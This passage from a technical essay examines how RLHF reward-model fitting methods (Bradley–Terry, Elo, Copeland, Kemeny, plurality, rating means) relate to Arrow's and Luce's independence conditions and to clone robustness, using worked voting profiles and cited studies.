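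| x with z, y with z | x over z by 2.94, y over z by 0.12 | x, y, z |
| x with y, y with z | y over x by 0.32, y over z by 0.12 | y, z, x |

The last ranking puts z above x, although 95 of the 100 annotators prefer x to z. In the second row, nobody compares x with y, so their order depends entirely on people's opinions of z. Arrow's condition requires that order to depend only on preferences between x and y. If no chain of comparisons connects two responses, the data don't determine their order.

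### When the reward function cannot fit every score

The proof also lets each response's score be set independently, which a reward model does not. As a simple example, suppose the reward is a multiple of the response's length, and x has 200 words, z 150 and y 100. The developer can fit only one number, the reward per word. The ranking is x, z, y if that number is positive and the reverse if it is negative.

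To find the sign, start from a reward of zero per word and check which direction reduces the loss. The best reward per word has the same sign as

$$\sum_{\{a,b\}}\big(p(a,b)-\tfrac12\big)\big(\ell(a)-\ell(b)\big),$$

where ℓ is the length and the sum counts each pair once. With length in hundreds of words, the sum is 0.13 for profile A and −0.08 for profile B. The reward model therefore learns to prefer longer responses from profile A and shorter ones from profile B.

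Again, x and y change places although nobody's preference between them has changed, so this rule also fails Arrow's condition. In profile B, Borda ranks x well above z, but the length-based reward ranks z above x even though 95 people prefer x. A real reward model has far more parameters than this one, so its errors are likely to be smaller, but the Borda theorem doesn't guarantee that its ranking will match Borda's.

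### Elo's sequential updates

Arpad Elo developed his rating system for chess, and people have since used it to rank language models. Instead of fitting all the results together, it updates two ratings after each comparison. If a beats b,

$$r(a)\leftarrow r(a)+K\Big(1-\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)\Big),$$

and b loses the same amount. An expected win moves the ratings a little, and a surprising win moves them a lot. The constant K sets the size of the steps. Chess ratings use larger units, but the calculation is otherwise the same.

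In the working notes *A Propos of Soft Condorcet Optimization and The Elo Rating System*, Diaz shows that each Elo update is a gradient descent step on the Bradley–Terry loss for one comparison. When the ratings settle, each alternative's predicted wins equal its actual wins, as in the proof above. Diaz concludes that two alternatives with the same win–loss record get the same rating. This holds when every pair is compared equally often, but it can fail when one alternative has faced stronger opponents.

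With a constant K, Elo ratings never fully settle, and recent results count for more. Suppose x and y both start at 0, K is 1, and each beats the other once. If x wins first, the ratings move to 0.5 and −0.5. Because x is now favored, y gains more from winning the second comparison and finishes ahead by 0.23 to −0.23. If y wins first, x finishes ahead. The same answers from the same people can therefore produce either ranking, so Elo isn't strictly a function of the profile. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to all the results at once avoids this problem.

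Under Elo, too, comparisons with z can decide the order of x and y. If all three start at 0 and y beats x, y moves to 0.5 and x to −0.5. If x then beats z three times, its rating rises to 0.12, 0.44 and then 0.64, which puts it above y without another comparison between the two. If x had lost those three comparisons, it would have stayed below y.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Developers often reduce several people's answers to one majority label before they fit the reward model. In profile A, a 58–42 split and a 95–5 split each become a win for one alternative and a loss for the other. An alternative's average win fraction is then the share of head-to-head contests it wins. Ranking by the number of contests won is the *Copeland rule*, which Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951. Since Bradley–Terry fitting ranks by average win fraction, Halpern and colleagues conclude that majority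 labels make it follow Copeland instead of Borda.

This step changes the top-ranked alternative in profile A from x, which ranks first with the original win fractions, to y. With majority labels, y wins both its contests, x wins one and z wins none. Because these labels contain no disagreement, no finite scores minimize the loss, and keeping the scores finite requires a small penalty on large scores or stopping the training early.

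Copeland ranks x and y the same way in profiles A and B, so it takes different profiles to show that it fails. Three annotators are enough:

| Annotator | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, y, z | x, y, z |
| 2 | y, z, x | y, z, x |
| 3 | z, x, y | x, z, y |

The first profile is Condorcet's cycle, in which each alternative wins one contest, so all three tie. In the second profile, annotator 3 moves z below x but still prefers x to y. Now x wins two contests, y wins one and z wins none. Copeland puts x above y in the second profile but not in the first, so it violates Arrow's condition.

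With four alternatives, the order can reverse completely. Suppose a majority prefers x to y, but x loses to both z and w, while y beats both. Copeland then ranks y above x, with two wins to one. If majorities come to prefer x to z and w, x has three wins and moves above y. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (Holliday, 2025) cites David McGarvey's 1953 proof that every pattern of majorities arises from some profile of rankings. McGarvey's construction can also reverse x's losses to z and w without changing anyone's preference between x and y.

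Holliday's own method elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins, counting a head-to-head tie as half a win for each side. If candidates have the same number of wins, it elects the one with the smallest loss. This tie-break produces a single winner more often than Copeland does, but it doesn't bring the rule any closer to Arrow's condition, because the size of each loss is also information about other candidates.

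Copeland violates Arrow's condition only when majorities tie or form a cycle in at least one of the two profiles being compared. If majority preferences form a strict ranking in both profiles, Copeland returns that ranking in each, and pairwise majority satisfies the condition. Among more than 300 US elections with ranked ballots and at least three candidates, Holliday knows of only two without a Condorcet winner. But a list of generated responses can be much longer than a ballot. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical result that, with just three labelers, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. A cycle among low-ranked responses might do little harm, but Copeland can't avoid profiles with cycles altogether.

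#### One label per comparison

Xiao and colleagues point out that most datasets have only one label for each comparison, so each comparison is already a win or a loss and no majority vote is necessary. They argue that standard RLHF therefore ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) repeats this conclusion.

The conclusion is true of the recorded labels, but one person's answer is a poor guide to the majority's preference when opinion is divided. In profile A, y is the Condorcet winner, but x is the most likely to win both its comparisons if a developer asks one randomly chosen annotator about each pair, choosing a new annotator each time. The probability that x wins both is 0.42 × 0.95, or about 40%, compared with 0.58 × 0.53, or about 31%, for y. z wins both about 2% of the time, and the labels form a cycle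 about 27% of the time.

On average, x wins 1.37 of its two comparisons and y wins 1.11, which equal their total win fractions. Collecting one label per pair therefore gives a noisy version of Borda. A reward model that pools answers from many similar prompts would probably average out much of this noise and move closer to Borda, not to the majority. To get Copeland for the whole group of annotators, a developer has to ask enough people about each pair to learn what the majority prefers.

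This also helps to reconcile two accounts of RLHF. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens training a reward model to finding a Copeland winner, whereas Siththaranjan and colleagues compare it to Borda. The Copeland description fits data that record only the majority's choice for each pair, while the Borda description fits data that keep the win fractions. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) make a related distinction in *Differential Voting*. Bradley–Terry fitting on a single pair always gives the majority's choice the higher score, and it differs from majority rule only when the same scores have to fit several pairs.

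### Plurality

Plurality ranks alternatives by how many people put them first. A developer uses plurality when they show annotators four responses, ask each person to pick the best, and count the picks.

In profile A, y has 53 first places, x has 42 and z has 5, so plurality ranks y above x. Now suppose 20 of the 53 people who rank the responses y, x, z change their ranking to z, y, x. The new totals are 42 for x, 33 for y and 25 for z, so plurality ranks x above y. Plurality therefore fails Arrow's condition, because its ranking of x and y changed even though nobody changed their preference between the two.

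Arrow's theorem doesn't imply this failure, because plurality also violates unanimity. If everyone prefers a to b but puts some third alternative first, a and b both get zero votes and tie.

A developer can't determine from pairwise data alone how plurality would rank the responses. If half the annotators rank three responses x > y > z and the other half rank them z > y > x, then x and z split the first places equally. If the two halves instead rank them y > x > z and z > x > y, then y and z split the first places. Every pairwise win fraction is one half in both cases.

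| Share of annotators | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| Half | x, y, z | y, x, z |
| Half | z, y, x | z, x, y |

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use the same gap in the data to show that no method based on win fractions can reproduce random dictatorship, which picks each alternative with a probability equal to its share of first places. Such methods therefore can't reproduce plurality either, so a developer who wants to use plurality has to ask people for their favourites.

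### Kemeny and local independence

John Kemeny proposed in 1959 that the collective ranking should disagree with the annotators as little as possible. For each candidate ranking, his rule counts every case where an annotator orders a pair the other way, and it selects the ranking with the fewest such disagreements. In profile A, the ranking y, x, z has 42 disagreements over x and y, 47 over y and z, and 5 over x and z, for a total of 94. Every other ranking has more, so the rule selects y, x, z.

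When majority preferences form a strict ranking, Kemeny always returns it. As with Copeland, a violation of Arrow's condition therefore has to involve a cycle or a tie. The 23-voter example from Conitzer and colleagues provides one. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The three rankings with the fewest disagreements are:

| Ranking | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| B, C, A | 10 + 8 + 12 = 30 |
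| C, A, B | 8 + 11 + 13 = 32 |
| C, B, A | 13 + 12 + 8 = 33 |

Kemeny ranks B above A here. Suppose every voter moves C to the bottom of their ranking and keeps A and B in the same order. The only remaining disagreement is the 12–11 split over A and B, so Kemeny returns A, B, C. The order of A and B reverses although no voter changed their preference between them.

Kemeny's rule satisfies a weaker condition that Peyton Young called *local independence of irrelevant alternatives*. This condition requires any group of alternatives that occupy consecutive places in the collective ranking to stay in the same order when all other alternatives are deleted. Young proved that Kemeny's rule is the only one that satisfies both this condition and a short list of other standard axioms.

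Kemeny satisfies local independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires a group of alternatives ranked consecutively to keep its order when all the others are deleted. Suppose a different order of the group had fewer disagreements among its members. Using that order in the full ranking would lower the total number of disagreements, because every other alternative would still be above or below the whole group, leaving disagreements with the rest unchanged. But the original ranking already had the smallest possible total. If two orders tie, the rule has to break the tie the same way before and after the deletion.

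In the 23-voter example, the Kemeny ranking is B, C, A. Deleting A from the bottom leaves B above C, and deleting B from the top leaves C above A, as local independence requires. The condition does not cover the order of B and A, because C lies between them, and deleting C puts A above B. For any two neighbours in the Kemeny ranking, local independence guarantees that a majority does not prefer the lower one to the higher one.

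Borda lacks this guarantee. It ranks profile A as x, y, z, so x and y are neighbours. Deleting z leaves a majority vote between x and y, which y wins by 58 to 42.

An and colleagues list Arrow's condition and local independence under one heading in their table of axioms, and they mark Kemeny as violating it. Kemeny does violate Arrow's condition, but in general it satisfies local independence. A version of Kemeny that can choose only among the rankings a limited reward model can produce might violate local independence, because the proof above depends on being able to rearrange a group freely, and the better arrangement might not be available to such a model.

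#### Training towards Kemeny

Finding the Kemeny ranking gets difficult with many alternatives. Ten responses already have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and no known method is fast in every case. An and colleagues instead suggest training a reward model with a smooth approximation. If an annotator prefers a to b, their loss is

$$\sigma\left(-\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\tau}\right).$$

When τ is small, this is close to 0 if the scores agree with the annotator and close to 1 if they disagree. Its sum over all comparisons is roughly the number of disagreements, which Kemeny minimises.

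Diaz compares the same kind of loss with Elo. With τ = 1, the update for each comparison is the Elo update multiplied by σ(r(a) − r(b)). If the scores strongly contradict a comparison, this factor is close to zero and the scores hardly move. The loss can therefore have several local minima, unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, and training might stop at a ranking that isn't the best.

An and colleagues also propose a loss for Copeland, but their argument for it is weaker. They prove that, in the limit, a certain score counts each alternative's head-to-head wins. These are wins under the fitted rewards, not the annotators' majorities, so the proof doesn't show that the fitted ranking matches Copeland's. The loss also weights each pair by its majority margin. In the limit where only the order of the rewards matters, minimising the total loss is the same as minimising disagreements, which gives Kemeny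 again. A developer who wants Copeland would do better to take majority labels first.

### Mean and median ratings

The mean and median of a response's ratings do not depend on the ratings of other responses, so both rules satisfy the rating version of Arrow's condition.

Neither rule satisfies the original condition, as the previous section showed for the mean. For the median, suppose one annotator gives x a 9 and y an 8, another gives x a 3 and y a 2, and a third prefers y. If the third annotator gives x a 4 and y a 7, the medians are 4 and 7, so y ranks first. If the third annotator gives x a 0 and y a 1, the medians are 3 and 2, so x ranks first. Everyone still ranks the two responses the same way. (How far one extreme rating can move the mean or the median is a separate question.)

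Processing the ratings can undo the result. For example, a developer might subtract each annotator's average rating from all of that person's scores, because some annotators are more generous than others. If everyone rates every response, this shifts every response's mean by the same amount, so the order by mean stays the same. The order by median can change, because each annotator's ratings shift by a different amount and a different person's rating may end up in the middle.

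The mean can also violate Arrow's condition if each person's ratings are divided by their standard deviation. Suppose an annotator gives x a 4 and y a 7. If they give z a 5.5, the gap between x and y is 2.45 standard deviations. If they give z a 0, the gap is 1.05. Their preference for y over x then counts for less than half as much, solely because they rated z differently. If other annotators slightly prefer x, this change could reverse the collective order of x and y.

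Missing ratings can also make the comparison between mean ratings unfair. If strict annotators happen to rate x and generous ones rate y, then y may get the higher mean because of who rated it. The rule still satisfies Arrow's condition, because each mean depends only on that response's own ratings.

### Results

The table gives a change that exposes each failure. No change in the table alters any annotator's preference between the two alternatives in question.

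| Rule | What determines the order of two alternatives | Change that exposes the failure | Arrow's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | The majority between the two | None exists | Satisfies, but can return a cycle |
| Borda | Average win fractions | Profile A to profile B | Fails |
| Bradley–Terry, free scores and even comparisons | Average win fractions | Profile A to profile B | Fails |
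| Bradley–Terry, reward based on length | Lengths and win fractions of all responses | Profile A to profile B | Fails |
| Elo | Results against all opponents, in sequence | x beats z three times instead of losing | Fails |
| Copeland, including Bradley–Terry with majority labels | Number of majority contests won | In Condorcet's cycle, one annotator moves z below x | Fails |
| Plurality | Number of first places | In profile A, 20 people move z to the top | Fails |
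| Kemeny | Ranking with the fewest disagreements | In the 23-voter example, everyone moves C to the bottom | Fails, but satisfies local independence |
| Mean rating | Ratings of the two | An annotator changes the size of the gap between x and y | Fails, but satisfies the rating version |
| Median rating | Ratings of the two | An annotator lowers both ratings | Fails, but satisfies the rating version |

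## A different condition with the same name, and near-duplicate responses

Writers on preference learning sometimes say that Bradley–Terry assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, and sometimes that it violates it. *Whose Preferences?*, a set of lecture slides from the Stanford course Machine Learning from Human Preferences, makes the first claim. Profiles A and B establish the second, because moving z reverses the fitted order of x and y. Both claims are true because the first is about the probability of choosing an alternative from a list, while the second is about a collective ranking.

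### Luce's condition on choice probabilities

The psychologist Duncan Luce published his condition in 1959. Let P(a | S) be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator picks a from the set S. Luce's independence condition requires that, for any two sets S and T that both contain a and b,

$$\frac{P(a\mid S)}{P(b\mid S)}=\frac{P(a\mid T)}{P(b\mid T)}.$$

Adding alternatives to the list may make a and b less likely choices, but it must reduce both probabilities in the same proportion.

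The condition follows from the *logit model*, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists:

$$P(a\mid S)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{\sum_{c\in S}e^{r(c)}}.$$

With two alternatives, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Dividing P(a | S) by P(b | S) cancels the sum and leaves

$$\frac{P(a\mid S)}{P(b\mid S)}=e^{r(a)-r(b)},$$

which doesn't depend on what else is in S.

Conversely, Luce's condition implies the logit model if every probability is positive. Let v(a) be the probability of choosing a from the full set of alternatives. Luce's condition then gives P(a | S)/P(b | S) = v(a)/v(b) for any a and b in a smaller set S. Since the probabilities in S add up to 1, P(a | S) must be v(a) divided by the sum of v over S. Setting r(a) = log v(a) gives the logit model, so the two assumptions are equivalent.

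*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a population that would choose this way. Each person values alternative a at r(a) plus a random amount g(a), drawn from a standard Gumbel distribution, and picks the alternative they value most. Because e^(−g(a)) is exponentially distributed with mean 1, e^(−r(a)−g(a)) can be treated as an exponential waiting time with rate e^(r(a)). The alternative with the highest value has the shortest wait. If the waiting times are independent, the chance that a comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the logit formula.

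This argument requires the random amounts to be independent across alternatives, so someone unusually fond of one phrasing of an answer must be no more likely than anyone else to be fond of another. That is hard to believe when the two phrasings differ by one word.

### Why both claims are true

Luce's condition compares choices from different lists while people's preferences stay the same. Arrow's condition keeps the list fixed and changes people's preferences. The scores fitted to profiles A and B show the difference. This table gives the odds of choosing x over y that the fitted scores imply:

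| List on offer | Scores fitted to profile A | Scores fitted to profile B |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| x, y, z | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The odds are the same for both lists within each column, as Luce's condition requires, but they fall from above 1 to below 1 between the columns, which violates Arrow's condition. Luce's condition is a property of the fitted model and holds however badly the model fits, while Arrow's applies to the procedure that turns annotators' preferences into scores.

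The annotators' own choices need not satisfy Luce's condition. In profile A, 95 people would pick x from the list {x, z} and five would pick z, a ratio of 19. Adding y to the list leaves 42 choosing x and five z, so the ratio falls to 8.4.

Pairwise data alone can also reveal a violation. If Luce's condition holds, the odds for three pairs must satisfy

$$\frac{p(a,b)}{p(b,a)}\cdot\frac{p(b,c)}{p(c,b)}=\frac{p(a,c)}{p(c,a)}.$$

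In profile A, the odds of x over y are 0.72 and the odds of y over z are 1.13, so the odds of x over z should be 0.82. They are actually 19, which is why no set of scores could reproduce profile A.

Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies Arrow's condition in one special case, when it is applied only to profiles whose win fractions satisfy the equation above for every three alternatives. The model then fits the win fractions exactly, and the fitted lead of x over y is log(p(x, y)/p(y, x)), which depends only on preferences between x and y. On these profiles it gives the same ranking as pairwise majority. Anyone who defends Bradley–Terry on this ground has to show that annotators' preferences fit the model, because the model's assumption that they do is not evidence.

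Two more conditions go by the same name. John Nash's, from his 1950 theory of bargaining, requires that if two people would settle on an agreement from one set, they also settle on it from any subset that contains it, provided that the outcome if talks fail stays the same. Amartya Sen's *contraction consistency* applies the same idea to choice in general, so anything chosen from a set must also be chosen from any subset that contains it. Both resemble deletion stability but restrict only the choice, not the whole ranking. Borda violates contraction consistency in profile A because it chooses x from {x, y, z} but y from {x, y}.

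### Dog, cat and feline

Xu and colleagues use a small example to show why Luce's condition is a poor assumption about text. A language model has to guess a person's favourite pet, and half the population prefers dogs and half prefers cats. Offered "dog" and "cat", people choose each half the time. The developer then adds "feline" to the list. The logit model gives the three words equal scores, so it predicts that each gets a third of the choices. But "feline" means the same as "cat". Dog lovers should still choose "dog", and cat lovers should divide themselves between the other two words:

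| Word | Logit model | What people would do |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| cat | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| feline | 1/3 | 1/4 |

(Economists know this as the red bus/blue bus problem, after a version about commuters.)

The error affects training when a developer fits the model to choices from the longer list. To match the right-hand column, the model must score "dog" log 2, or 0.69, above each of the other words. It then predicts that two thirds of people prefer "dog" to "cat", although the population is evenly split.

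Making individual choices noisy doesn't remove the problem. Suppose each dog lover follows the logit model with a strength of 9 for "dog" and 1 for each of the other words, and each cat lover with a strength of 1 for "dog" and 9 for each of the others. From {dog, cat}, the population chooses each word half the time. From all three, it chooses "dog" about 44% of the time and "cat" about 28%. The ratio between the two words changes, so the population violates Luce's condition even though every individual satisfies it. Xu and colleagues list such mixtures among the models that satisfy the condition, but they do so only in special cases, such as when everyone has the same strengths.

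### Choosing from four responses

Xu and colleagues tested the effect on a reward model in work from 2023–24. They used a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and collected responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, while GPT-4 tended to give more information. They used two training sets of 800 queries. Each query in the first set had one response from each model, and each query in the second had one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses. GPT-4 also acted as the annotators. The researchers asked it to choose as someone who wanted to learn more with probability 0.7, and as someone who wanted a concise answer with probability 0.3. It chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time in both sets.

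They then trained a reward model on each set, using a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the base, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs picked the preferred response about 70% of the time and almost always scored the GPT-4 response higher. The model trained on queries with four responses picked the preferred response less than 50% of the time and tended to score the GPT-3.5 response higher.

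The reversal occurs because the three longer GPT-4 responses split 70% of the choices, about 23% each, while the single brief GPT-3.5 response gets 30%. To match these figures, the GPT-3.5 response's score must be higher by log(30/23.3), or about 0.25. Under Luce's condition, a population that picks the brief response 30% of the time from a pair would pick it only 12.5% of the time against three longer ones. The simulated annotators still picked it about 30% of the time, and the fitting procedure can fit the excess only by raising its score.

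The experiment used a single question and no human annotators, so it gives no estimate of how often this happens in practice. The models are also long out of date, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on which models write the responses. A better reward model would match the misleading choice frequencies more closely.

#### How many places each kind of response takes

A theorem in the same paper covers a more general case. Suppose there are two kinds of response, and each person likes one kind and is indifferent between responses of the same kind. A share ζ of the sampled responses is of the first kind, and each query contains k responses. Among queries that contain both kinds, the first kind takes up an average share of

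$$F(\zeta)=\frac{\zeta-\zeta^{k}}{1-\zeta^{k}-(1-\zeta)^{k}}$$

of the places. If both kinds had equal scores, the model would expect people to choose the first kind exactly this often. When people choose it less often, its fitted score falls below the other's, even if most people prefer it. Xu and colleagues prove that with enough data the trained language model then produces almost nothing but the second kind. The same happens with DPO.

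In one simulation, 60% of people preferred the first kind of response, which made up 80% of the samples. With four responses per query, F is about 66%, so the majority's preferred kind loses. Sampling more of the responses that people like makes the result worse, because those people's votes are split among more responses.

With two responses per query, F is one half for every value of ζ. Every pair that contains both kinds has one of each, so the kind that most people prefer gets the higher score. Ordinary pairwise training therefore largely avoids the fault. Longer lists do occur in practice. For example, a customer service agent can choose one of several suggested replies, and the developer can then train on those choices.

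Xu and colleagues suggest converting a choice from a list into several pairwise choices, but warn that this might have its own flaws. The obvious conversion, which counts the chosen response as beating every other response on the list, doesn't help here. In 100 queries from their experiment, the 30 choices of the GPT-3.5 response would each count as three wins over GPT-4 responses, making 90, while the 70 choices of a GPT-4 response would each count as only one win over GPT-3.5. The fitted odds would still be 90 to 70 in favour of GPT-3.5. Full rankings, which InstructGPT's contractors gave, avoid this because someone who prefers the longer answers would rank all three above the brief one and so also contribute three wins.

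Pairwise queries don't protect every training method from the effects of near-duplicate responses. *Inclusive learning* is meant to reproduce the range of people's preferences, and it treats the language model's own probability for each response as that response's strength. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea, which has 10 possible wordings, and 40% prefer another, which has 100. Each wording of the first idea should then be 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second. The total probabilities of the two ideas are in the ratio 15 to 100, so the language model expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since a long answer can be worded in more ways. Standard RLHF and DPO avoid this problem because they adjust each response's probability relative to its starting value. If all wordings of an idea have the same score, training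 multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, however many there are.

### Which responses the developer compares

Pairwise training still has a related weakness, because the ranking depends on which responses appear in the comparisons. Under the weighted Borda score, x ranks above y in profile A only if z makes up more than 16% of the draws. If the developer samples x and y equally often, z must appear more than about 0.38 times as often as either of them.

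The weights can change simply because the sample contains several versions of the same response. Suppose the developer compares every sampled response with every other, and annotators feel the same about all copies of a response:

| Copies of x | Copies of y | Copies of z | Higher of x and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | x |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | y |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | x |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | y |

In the last row, adding copies of x moves it below y. The copies tie with one another, while y beats each of them 58 to 42.

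If the population satisfied Luce's condition, the fitted scores would reproduce every win fraction whatever the weights, so the ranking would not depend on the sample. Profile B comes close to satisfying it, and y stays ahead of x under any weights because x and y do equally well against z. The ranking depends on the sample to the extent that people's preferences depart from the model.

Developers usually sample the responses from a language model, which tends to produce the same few answers in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of wordings of each answer reflects how the developer sampled and filtered the responses as much as what people prefer. A developer who collects a second round of comparisons, with responses sampled from an updated model, may therefore get a different ranking of the same responses from the same annotators.

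### Robustness to approximate clones

Voting theorists have studied a similar problem since 1987, when Nicolaus Tideman proposed *independence of clones*. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. Tideman's condition requires that adding or removing clones not change the winner, except that one clone may replace another.

Exact clones are rare among generated responses, so Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, extend the idea to approximate clones. They represent each response as a point in space, for example by using an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text. Take a set M of responses with fitted scores r, and add a new response a′ within a distance ε of some a that is already in M. Refitting gives scores r′. The method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for every set M and every tolerance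 δ > 0, there is some ε > 0 small enough to guarantee that

$$|r'(a)-r'(a')|\le\delta \quad\text{and}\quad |r'(b)-r(b)|\le\delta\ \text{ for every } b \text{ in } M.$$

The definition requires that near-duplicates get nearly the same score and that adding one hardly changes any existing score. It applies only when the win fractions in the data match those in the population. With less data, the developer might learn something about the original from extra comparisons involving a near-duplicate, and the scores should then change.

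Standard Bradley–Terry fitting fails this condition even for an exact copy. Procaccia and colleagues prove it with three groups of annotators, each of which follows its own Bradley–Terry model with these strengths:

| Share of annotators | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 30% | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 30% | 1 | 100 | 10 |

Across the population, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. If each response's comparison with itself counts as half a win, the win fractions sum to 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. Adding a copy of c gives b another 0.64 but a only 0.45, so b overtakes a, 2.14 to 2.04. Because the copy is at distance zero from the original, no choice of ε prevents this reversal.

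A developer can handle exact copies by merging their data before training. Merging works less well for near-duplicates, because the developer has to decide how similar two responses must be to be merged, and a tiny difference in similarity near the cutoff changes the result.

Switching to a rule that handles exact copies well may not be enough either. Maximal lotteries, for instance, are unaffected by exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues note that approximate clones can change the lottery no matter how close they are to the original.

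### Weighting each response by its share of the space

Procaccia and colleagues modify the Bradley–Terry loss so that responses in crowded regions count for less. The weight w(a) is the share of the whole response space that lies closer to a than to any other response in the data. The weighted loss is

$$L_w(r)=\sum_{a\neq b}w(a)\,w(b)\,p(a,b)\log\big(1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a w(a)\,r(a)^2.$$

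Each comparison counts in proportion to the weights of both responses, and the last term keeps the scores finite.

Their example uses a square with sides of length 1 as the response space and three of its corners as the responses. They then add a fourth response near one of the corners:

| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
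| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | not in the data | 0.395 |

The two neighbours have a combined weight of 0.42, compared with 0.375 for the original response alone. The increase would shrink towards zero if the new response moved closer to the corner. One neighbour has much more weight than the other, but this hardly matters because annotators feel nearly the same about both.

The proof that the weighted loss is robust to approximate clones changes the original fitting problem into the new one in three steps. First, it replaces the old weights with the new ones, giving the original response the combined weight of itself and the new response. This changes the weights only slightly because the two responses are close together. Next, it splits the original response into two exact copies that share its weight, which doesn't change any score. Finally, it replaces the second copy's win fractions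 with those of the new response, which are only slightly different. Because the penalty makes the loss curve upwards in every direction, these small changes to the loss move its minimum, and therefore the scores, by at most a constant times √ε.

That constant depends on the data, and no single value of ε works for every dataset. The constant grows as λ shrinks and as the smallest weight in the set shrinks, so the guarantee is weaker for a sample that is already crowded.

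#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that each annotator's reward changes gradually with distance. Formally, the rewards of any two responses differ by at most a constant K times the distance between them. But adding the word "not" to a piece of medical advice may barely move its embedding, while it could reverse everyone's opinion of the advice. The bound would then hold only with a very large K, and the guarantee would be weak for responses at realistic distances.

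It also assumes that the data contain the true win fraction for every pair and that each response has its own free score. In practice, a response often appears in only one comparison, and a neural network computes all the scores. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one alternative. This would provide more comparisons per alternative but require deciding how to form the groups.

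Their experiment relaxes both assumptions. They had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris focused on food, art or romance, and simulate three types of annotator with the same proportions and preference orders as in the proof. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which are close to the ones about food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. With the standard loss, romance had the highest average score in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. With the weighted loss, the average scores stayed roughly the same between datasets. Since the researchers built the population to produce this reversal, the experiment shows that the correction can work with neural networks and text embeddings but, as they acknowledge, not how common the problem is.

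#### Choosing the distance

The weights depend on how the developer measures distance. Suppose two responses give the same advice, one bluntly and the other gently. A distance based on content treats them as near-duplicates and makes them share a weight, while a distance based on tone gives each its own. The right choice depends on whether annotators care about tone. The developer also has to choose the space whose volume determines the weights. For the Paris experiment, Procaccia and colleagues used a cube in the embedding space and found similar results with other choices. Halpern and colleagues conclude that, with this method, developers have to specify when two responses are close instead of finding duplicates.

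This choice can decide the ranking. The weighted loss ranks responses by a weighted Borda score,

$$\sum_b w(b)\,p(a,b),$$

so the threshold from profile A still applies. If x and y have equal weights and z has more than 0.38 times the weight of either, x ranks above y. The number of copies of z no longer matters, but the size of the region around z does. An odd response far from all the others gets a large weight, so comparisons with it count for more than they would under the standard loss. The weighted method therefore removes an accidental influence on the ranking and puts a deliberate one in its place, which is an improvement if the developer can defend the choice of distance.

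### How clone robustness relates to Arrow's condition

Procaccia and colleagues derive their condition from Tideman's, not Arrow's. Clone robustness concerns adding a response while people's preferences stay the same, so it is closer to deletion stability, but it is much less demanding because it covers only near-duplicates. In profile A, a clone-robust method may let z lift x above y, provided a second copy of z makes almost no further difference. Under Arrow's condition, people's opinions of z cannot affect the order of x and y.

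A method can satisfy either condition without the other. If x, y and z have equal weights, the weighted loss gives the same ranking as ordinary Borda, so it violates Arrow's condition on profiles A and B. The contrived rule from earlier follows the majority when there are two alternatives and annotator 1 when there are more. It satisfies Arrow's condition on every fixed set, but adding a copy of x to {x, y} can reverse the order of x and y. A rule that decides every pair by the same test, such as pairwise majority, avoids this because a new copy of x does not affect the comparison between x and y.

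Luce's condition works against clone robustness when people choose from lists. If "feline" is added to a list containing "dog" and "cat", the condition requires the shares of "dog" and "cat" to fall by the same proportion, whereas a sensible treatment of near-duplicates requires only the share of "cat" to fall. The property called "independence of irrelevant alternatives" in Bradley–Terry therefore makes the model fail on redundant responses, although a developer might expect from the name that it would help.

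## Whether failing Arrow's condition counts against a rule

No rule can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, so failing the independence condition is not enough to disqualify a rule. However, the harm caused by failing it varies greatly between rules.

### Spoilers and vote-splitting

The usual argument for the condition is that it stops an unpopular candidate from winning because two popular ones divide their supporters. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, gives an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries:

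| Share of voters | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |
| 35% | Kasich, Trump, Rubio | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |

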